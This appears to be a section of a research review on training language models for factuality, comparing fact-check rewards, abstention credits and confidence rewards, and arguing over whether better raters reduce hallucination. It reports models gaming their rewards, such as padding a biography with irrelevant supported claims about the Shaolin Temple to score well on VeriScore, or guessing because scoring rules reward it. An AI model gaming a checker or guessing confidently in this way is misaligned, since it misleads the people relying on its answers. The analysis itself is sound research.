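When a team repeated the FAITH experiment, the model never declined to answer on three of the four question sets and almost never on the fourth, although a classifier had marked between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown to the model. The team had to leave out the retrieval step because its data was missing.

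Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about such gaps. Only FAITH's developers had replied by the time of writing. They supplied the missing data too late for the experiments and confirmed that they had lost a configuration file.

### Five methods on one model

For the shared comparison, the team applied every method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows percentages of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, then results for 490 biographies. The last column counts only claims that another language model classified as relevant to the prompt.

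| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 15.4 | 81.2 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 85.1 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 81.3 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 53.4 | 41.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
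| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

The preprint's main finding is that no method significantly beat the untrained model on any of the four tests, with two exceptions. Both are scores on biographies that count only relevant claims. One is FAITH's precision, but FAITH's training had cut the average biography from 274 words to three, so there was very little text to score. The other is FactGRPO's F1 at 20, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. The gain is not significant for F1 at 23.

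Another result weakens the null finding. When the team checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, FactGRPO scored significantly higher than the untrained model. Whether the method works therefore depends partly on the source used for checking.

On SimpleQA, FactGRPO more than tripled the share of wrong answers, and FAITH answered every question and got 95% of them wrong. In both cases, the harm came from the imitation stage, before any reward was applied. After that stage alone, the FactGRPO model declined only 41.6% of the questions. The rewards then changed little, moving precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points for every method tested.

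The comparison also puts some of the methods at a disadvantage. FLAME depends on the model imitating its own answers, but here the model imitated answers by Llama-2 70B. All five methods used small adapters, and the team trained each model only once. Before training with any of these methods, the model already declined 81% of the SimpleQA questions, which left little room for methods that teach a model to decline. The preprint covers only one 8-billion-parameter model, and two of its four authors, Amatya and Setty, are affiliated with the company Factiverse.

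### Padding

Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision for every model that wrote long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca Fact. In one case, the team asked a FactGRPO model for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin. The model wrote that it wasn't sure it had any information, then described the Shaolin Temple. This answer scored 0.84 on VeriScore, where the maximum is just under 1.

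However, fact-check training may not cause most of this padding. The untrained model lost about as much precision as the others, 7 points on biographies and 13 on Alpaca Fact. Among the methods that wrote long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained irrelevant claims, and FactGRPO had the lowest rate at 36%. The filter also removes too much. In the human audit, annotators agreed with only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels, so the real losses are probably considerably smaller.

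### Knowing when to stop, or just saying less?

A model that declines more often may have recognised the questions it would get wrong, or it may just be declining more often regardless of whether it would be right. One way to tell is to compare the number of right answers it still gives with the number expected if it had declined as many questions at random. The table shows this comparison for three models, including the one that Chen and colleagues trained with an all-or-nothing reward.

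| | Attempted | Right | Right if declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing reward, per 100 PopQA questions | 91 → 45 | 20 → 18 | 10 |
| FLAME on the shared model, 1,000 SimpleQA questions | 188 → 149 | 34 → 32 | 27 |
| KnowRL's released model, 500 SimpleQA questions | 449 → 35 | 9 → 2 | 0.7 |

Chen and colleagues' model was clearly selective about which questions it declined, since it kept nearly twice as many right answers as it would have by declining at random. FLAME's model may have been slightly selective. For KnowRL, two right answers are too few to tell. KnowRL describes its model as learning the boundary of its knowledge, but SimpleQA is so hard for a model of this size that declining nearly every question would produce much the same results.

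With long answers, we also need to know what the model left out. *From Refuse to Richness* (August 2026) measures this with coverage rubrics, checklists of what a good answer to each question should include. Two language models each draft a list of required and optional points, and a third merges the drafts. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, if it covers all of them, up to 0.2 more for the optional ones. An answer with four out of five required points scores 0.64.

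A checklist is harder to satisfy with padding than a count of supported claims. In an answer about Leon Wildes, for example, supported facts about immigration law would raise the count but wouldn't cover any checklist point about his life. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already described a reward that combined a factual checklist, prepared in advance, with a penalty for excessive length.

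The researchers, from Peking University and Xiaomi, trained two small models with the same prompts and settings, changing only the reward. An answer is "clean" if a judge finds no unsupported sentence in it. Each cell shows the result for Qwen3-4B first, then for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Reward | Clean answers | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21% / 21% | 0.46 / 0.36 | 16.0 / 19.4 |
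| Clean answers only | 41% / 51% | 0.33 / 0.16 | 11.7 / 8.6 |
| Clean answers, detail and preference | 31% / 50% | 0.42 / 0.22 | 19.9 / 8.9 |
| Clean answers and checklist | 26% / 50% | 0.48 / 0.46 | 23.0 / 17.3 |
| Clean answers, checklist and preference | 27% / 38% | 0.50 / 0.46 | 24.9 / 17.8 |
| Checklist only | 10% / 15% | 0.55 / 0.53 | 36.0 / 34.5 |

Rewarding only clean answers made both models say less, which could account for much of the improvement. If every claim had the same independent chance of being supported before and after training, cutting the DeepSeek model's answers from 19.4 claims to 8.6 would raise the share of clean answers from 21% to about 50%. The actual figure was 51%. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 32%, compared with an actual 41%. Errors tend to cluster in certain answers, so the calculation probably exaggerates the effect of length.

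Adding the checklist let the DeepSeek model keep its 50% share of clean answers while covering more than before training. But the results differed depending on whether the prompt included a Wikipedia article, which matters for the rater-limit explanation. With an article, the share of clean biographies rose from about 23% to 73%, and the biographies got longer. When the model wrote from memory, the share rose from zero to between 3% and 17%, depending on the judge, while claims per biography fell from about 13 to 5. Qwen's share of clean biographies from memory fell below 1% under every reward. The researchers attribute the poor results from memory to the models' limited knowledge of the people, which this training doesn't change.

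The strict reward also hurt creative writing, where there is little to fact-check. Qwen's win rate against a fixed comparison model fell from 21% to 11% after training on clean answers alone, but rose to 38% with the checklist alone.

### Two readings of a null result

If training on a fact-check reward doesn't make a model more accurate, the cause may be that the model lacks the facts or that the scoring rule still favours guessing, rather than poor checking. KnowRL's last row supports this reading, because an evaluator with the answer key made no difference until declining to answer earned more than a wrong answer. The biographies written from memory also support it, because better feedback seems to have been able to do little except teach the models to write less.

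The other reading is that the checking programs were too inaccurate to test the idea, since a model trained against a checker as fallible as VeriScore learns partly from the checker's mistakes. A null result would then show only that inaccurate checking doesn't help, which the rater-limit explanation also predicts.

To choose between these readings, we need to know whether training raised the reward. If the reward rose and an independent measure of truth did not, the problem is probably the checker. If an accurate checker's reward rose and the model still made as many false claims, that would be evidence against the explanation. But in the shared comparison, the rewards mostly didn't rise. FLAME's model scored lower than the untrained model on FLAME's reward, and KnowRL's model scored about the same as the untrained model on KnowRL's. Those models had hardly responded to the feedback, so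 their results can't show whether better feedback would have helped.

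## Can hallucination fall without better fact-checking?

Some training methods don't use fallible raters, so they can test the rater-limit explanation in a different way. In some, a program grades answers against a key and catches nearly every wrong one. If models trained this way still learn to guess, better checking is not enough to stop hallucination. Other methods reward a model according to its own confidence, without anyone looking anything up. A drop in hallucination under these methods would mean that better checking is not always necessary to reduce it.

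### Errors that exist before any feedback

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text without raters.

They prove that writing without errors is at least as hard as a simpler task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Take a mix of half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then, roughly,

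share of errors in the model's own text ≥ 2 × share of statements it misclassifies.

The full result subtracts two terms. The first is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies, and ordinary text prediction tends to keep it small.

Some facts, with birthdays as the standard example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound on errors for these facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

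Raters therefore can't be the original source of these errors. At most, their poor feedback explains why later training fails to remove them. Later training could remove them, because the bound doesn't apply to a model whose probabilities can move away from those it learned from text. For example, a program with a fixed list of questions and answers that replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

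### Why a perfect grader can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame scoring rules for the errors that remain. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Any answer with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. This scoring rule is the c = 0 case from the opening model.

Suppose a model is certain of the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

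| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right-or-wrong score | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | −28 |
| Answers only when certain | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The model that guesses scores higher under right-or-wrong grading, even though it makes 32 false statements and the other model makes none. A penalty of 3 points per error puts the other model ahead.

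The penalty of 3 comes from a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to put a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and it loses t/(1 − t) points for an error. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper mistakenly gives 2 for this case.) An answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline to answer. At 75%, the expected score is zero.

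"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong scoring and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its marking scheme could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still gets a better score on average than "I don't know" whenever the search fails to settle the question.

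The proof is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say, but its relevance to real chat models is less certain. Unlike a training reward, a benchmark affects a model only if developers train on similar tasks or choose between versions by their scores. Developers probably do both, but the paper includes no experiment on how changing the scoring affects a model.

### Training with an answer key

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers. A correct answer scored 1 point and anything else scored 0. The instructions told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but every problem had a solution, so this reply always scored 0.

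After training, all four models refused less often, and they almost never declined a question, even one with no answer. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8% and the other three refused 1% or less.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rewrite solvable problems, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares models trained without and with the unanswerable problems. The last row averages the published scores on five sets of solvable problems.

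| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| Refusals, factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| Refusals, competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| Accuracy, solvable problems | 53% → 50% | 53% → 50% | 49% → 47% | 34% → 32% |

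A small change in what earned a reward had a large effect on the three larger models, but it lowered their accuracy by two to four points. The smallest model hardly changed on mathematics, perhaps because it couldn't distinguish unanswerable problems from answerable ones.

Better checking can't explain the difference, because the answer key was just as reliable in the first version. The second version's key was arguably worse, since two of the researchers inspected a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten and found that only 87% were unanswerable.

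However, these experiments measure a narrow kind of hallucination. The unanswerable factual questions include "Where are all aliens located?", which is different from asking who an obscure king's mother was. All five sets of solvable problems are mathematical, so a model that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions may also have refused many factual questions it could have answered. The second version changed the training questions as well as the reward, so we can't attribute the whole effect to scoring.

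### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) looked for the same effect in finished models. They compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason before answering, on three tests: TruthfulQA, its Chinese counterpart HalluQA, and HaluEval, which asks the model to pick the correct answer from two candidates. The table shows three of the six pairs. Higher scores mean fewer hallucinations.

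| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

These results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning with answer keys. Four of the six reasoning models, including the lower two in the table, learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, not through reinforcement learning. The HaluEval scores are also suspicious. Choosing between two answers at random should give about 50%, so 11.6% suggests something else went wrong, such as the model failing to answer in the expected format. DeepSeek-R1's smaller drop is more relevant, but it comes from comparing a single pair of models that may differ in other ways.

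Li and Ng show theoretically that a model can stay confidently wrong even when the grader is perfect. Reinforcement learning works by favouring better attempts over worse ones. If the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, every attempt scores 0, so there is no better attempt to favour. The model also never sees the correct answer in the answer key.

Their remedy supports the case for more checking. They trained models on mathematics problems and on questions that require several facts. A program checked the final answer and compared each sentence of the model's reasoning with relevant Wikipedia passages. The resulting model did clearly better on HaluEval than one trained on the same questions but rewarded only for final answers. Both were graded with the answer key, so the extra checking presumably made the difference. KnowRL's developers found little benefit from a similar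 reward, so the value of checking the reasoning may depend on the details.

### Credit for "I don't know"

A more direct test of the scoring rule keeps the same answer key but changes the score for declining to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) explains why this change matters in GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Like Meta's online training, GRPO favours answers that score above the average of a group written for the same question.

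Suppose the group has three wrong answers and one "I don't know". If all four earn −1, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the question. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, the average is −0.75, so training favours declining. In *TruthRL*'s experiments with this reward, the model declined more often during training on questions where declining was the better option, and less often where at least one answer in the group was right.

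Standard GRPO also divides the differences by their standard deviation. In a group with one "I don't know" and three wrong answers, declining gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whether their rewards differ by a whole point or a tenth of a point. So when no answer in the group is right, a small credit for declining has the same effect as a large one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used such a small credit for declining. On short questions, a correct answer earned 1, declining earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0. They trained two small models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. The table shows percentages of questions before and after training, with the share declined calculated from the other two.

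| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, MiMo-7B | 36.5 → 45.9 | 61.5 → 27.9 | 2.0 → 26.2 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B | 33.7 → 45.4 | 65.9 → 28.9 | 0.4 → 25.7 |
| SimpleQA, MiMo-7B | 1.9 → 2.2 | 51.1 → 14.2 | 47.0 → 83.6 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B | 2.7 → 1.8 | 70.6 → 13.0 | 26.7 → 85.2 |

Wrong answers fell by more than half in every row, and right answers fell only for Qwen3-4B on SimpleQA. The models were also fairly good at declining the questions they would have gotten wrong. If MiMo-7B had declined SimpleQA questions at random, its right answers would have fallen to about 0.6%, but they stayed around 2%. For Qwen3-4B, the figures are 0.5% and 1.8%. The gains in right answers on TriviaQA are less informative, because part of the training data came from the same collection.

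The timing of the changes also suggests that the models could already partly distinguish the questions they could answer from those they couldn't. During MiMo-7B's training, wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped sharply within the first 40 steps, while right answers increased only later. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns to decline much faster than it learns to answer correctly.

But the researchers didn't train a comparison model without the credit for declining. The training data also included unanswerable mathematics problems and long answers that a program checked against documents, and these could also have made the model more cautious. KnowRL provides the cleaner comparison, because penalizing refusals as much as wrong answers eliminated the whole benefit.

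The new caution also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate, but only in half of the training prompts. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model no longer refused any unanswerable questions. A model may therefore have the information it needs to decline and still not use it unless instructed to.

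### Scoring rules need good graders

All these experiments had an answer key, so they can't show that a better scoring rule would work with ordinary raters. The opening model suggests that the rules depend heavily on accurate checking, because a wrong answer that the grader misses gets the same score as a right one. The table shows when declining is better than guessing if the grader is perfect. It also shows how poor the grader must be before guessing is always better, assuming the grader never marks a right answer wrong.

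| Scoring rule | Right | Declined | Wrong | Declining pays if the chance of being right is below | Every guess pays if the grader catches no more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% of errors |
| Small credit for declining | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| Three-level reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% | 33% |
| 75% confidence target | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% | 25% |
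| Schulman's proposal | 1 | 0 | −4 | 80% | 20% |

The last two columns always add up to 100%. For example, when declining earns the small credit of 0.1 points, a guess that is almost certainly wrong earns the same on average if the grader misses one error in ten, because each missed error earns 1 point. A grader with an answer key almost never misses an error, so declining scores better than such a guess. If raters caught only half of the errors, the guess would still score better than declining.

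The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study probably caught only about a fifth of the faulty outputs, and fewer when the text sounded assertive. With graders like these, every rule in the table would reward nearly every guess. Heavier penalties would help only if false alarms were rare.

The success of abstention rewards shows that even a perfect fact-checker needs a suitable scoring rule. It doesn't show that fact-checking was unimportant, because the arithmetic suggests that a suitable scoring rule also needs an accurate fact-checker.

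### Fact-checking before training

A reference-free reward comes from the model's own confidence or knowledge, without using outside documents during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, describes such a reward, although preparing the reward takes four steps and relies heavily on documents.

1. The untrained model answers each question eight times.
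2. A program extracts the factual claims from these answers.
3. A larger model compares each claim with up to ten Wikipedia passages and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
4. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant facts, become a checklist of about 11 facts per question. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a "truthfulness model", which scores new claims from 0 to 1 without looking anything up.

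Reinforcement learning then rewards answers for covering the checklist, not contradicting it, and making claims that the truthfulness model rates as true. The last of these gets half the weight. Smaller terms reward general quality and discourage excessive length.

The developers call this reward "fully external-knowledge-free" in one passage, but elsewhere they say that Wikipedia helps correct the model's mistakes. The second description is more accurate, because the method still relies on fact-checking and only moves it to an earlier stage, where it takes fewer resources. The method is therefore poor evidence that a model can become more truthful without outside help.

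The developers report better evidence in a side result, where they tested truthfulness models on equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was right 83.5% of the time after training on thousands of labels based on Wikipedia, and 81.0% of the time without that training, when given only a few examples in its prompt. So most of the ability to tell true claims from false ones was already there, and the training added only 2.5 points.

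That test was probably easier than real fact-checking because it left out the undecided claims, which outnumbered the refuted ones by more than four to one for this model. The undecided claims presumably include many obscure details, which a model may judge less reliably on its own.

The developers also tried rewarding the model with only the truthfulness scores. Precision rose from 46.8% to 69.6% on biographies, and from 43.5% to 72.4% on LongWiki, a test with questions based on Wikipedia articles. But recall at 32 on LongWiki fell from 0.66 to 0.37, so the model gave much less information. The checklist prevents this by rewarding coverage. The developers didn't try the untrained truthfulness model as a reward, so the results don't show how much the Wikipedia labels contributed.

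### Confidence compared with documents

The Baidu team compared its method with rewards that need no documents at any stage. One of these, Intuitor, trains the model to be more confident in its own output. The table shows four versions of the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The first four columns give factual precision, and the last gives recall at 32 on LongWiki. Factory is the set of deliberately hard questions from Meta's experiments.

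| Reward | Biographies | LongWiki | LongFact | Factory | LongWiki recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.7% | 53.2% | 76.0% | 28.6% | 0.503 |
| The model's confidence (Intuitor) | 52.7% | 58.0% | 77.4% | 29.4% | 0.505 |
| FActScore, using documents | 57.6% | 64.7% | 78.0% | 35.1% | 0.472 |
| Baidu's method | 55.7% | 59.7% | 78.3% | 38.3% | 0.663 |

Rewarding confidence improved precision on all four tests, and recall on LongWiki barely changed. So precision can rise a little without fact-checking and without making answers less complete.

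Feedback based on documents helped more than the confidence reward. The confidence reward produced a little under half of the gain from FActScore on biographies and LongWiki, about 70% on LongFact, where the gains were small, and only about an eighth on Factory. This fits the idea that a model's confidence is least useful on obscure subjects, although one run on 250 questions can't establish it.

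The comparison probably favours FActScore, because the biography test used almost the same checking procedure as the reward. The same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also judged the claims in all four tests, and the Baidu team used it to prepare its reward. If that judge wrongly accepts certain kinds of claim, the models trained with its help could learn to make more of those claims.

A different confidence reward, based on the model's estimate of whether each claim is true, gave a less favourable result. Training started from the base version of Qwen2.5. Precision rose on all four tests, and on three of them it was higher than with FActScore. But the model had become more accurate largely by leaving things out, and its recall at 64 on LongFact fell from 0.61 to 0.23.

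### What a model's confidence can't correct

Like FactTune's confidence-based version, these results suggest that models have usable information about which of their claims are doubtful. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this information appears in models' answers about their own knowledge and in their activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. In principle, a developer could use activations directly as a factuality reward, without raters or documents.

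A defender of the rater-limit explanation can accept all of this and reply that better-informed raters would also have made models use this information. As in the opening model, careful raters only need to ensure that doubtful claims lower a language model's expected reward, and the language model can use its own confidence to identify those claims. On this view, confidence rewards substitute for good raters, so their success doesn't show that poor raters didn't contribute to hallucination.

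This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original claim. If a model can learn caution from its own confidence, then raters who can't check facts are one obstacle to training a cautious model, and developers can get around it. Developers may also be able to reduce hallucination without better-informed raters by changing the imitation stage. FLAME had already improved accuracy by replacing some human-written examples with the model's own answers. Kalai and colleagues also cite work by Gekhman and others in which training on facts new to the model at first reduced hallucination and later increased it.

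The defender's stronger reply is that a model's confidence can't expose errors it makes with high confidence. Suppose an answer has 60 true claims, 25 false claims made with low confidence and 15 false claims made with high confidence. A perfect confidence reward could remove the 25 and raise precision from 60% to 80%, but it would leave the other 15 in place and might even increase the model's confidence in them. Only outside information could identify those 15 as false. Baidu's developers acknowledge this risk, which is why they used Wikipedia to train their truthfulness model.

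According to Kalai and colleagues, standard feedback training has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. Ordinary raters can often recognise these without looking anything up. Feedback therefore seems to work better on falsehoods that raters already know about, as the rater-limit explanation predicts.

We don't know what share of a chat model's errors are of this firmly held kind. Researchers could estimate it by asking a model each factual question 20 times and separating the wrong answers it repeats every time from those that vary. They could then train one copy with a confidence reward and another with a document-based reward, giving both the same credit for declining to answer. If the document-based reward removed many more of the repeated errors, the additional errors it removed would be ones that only better checking could fix.
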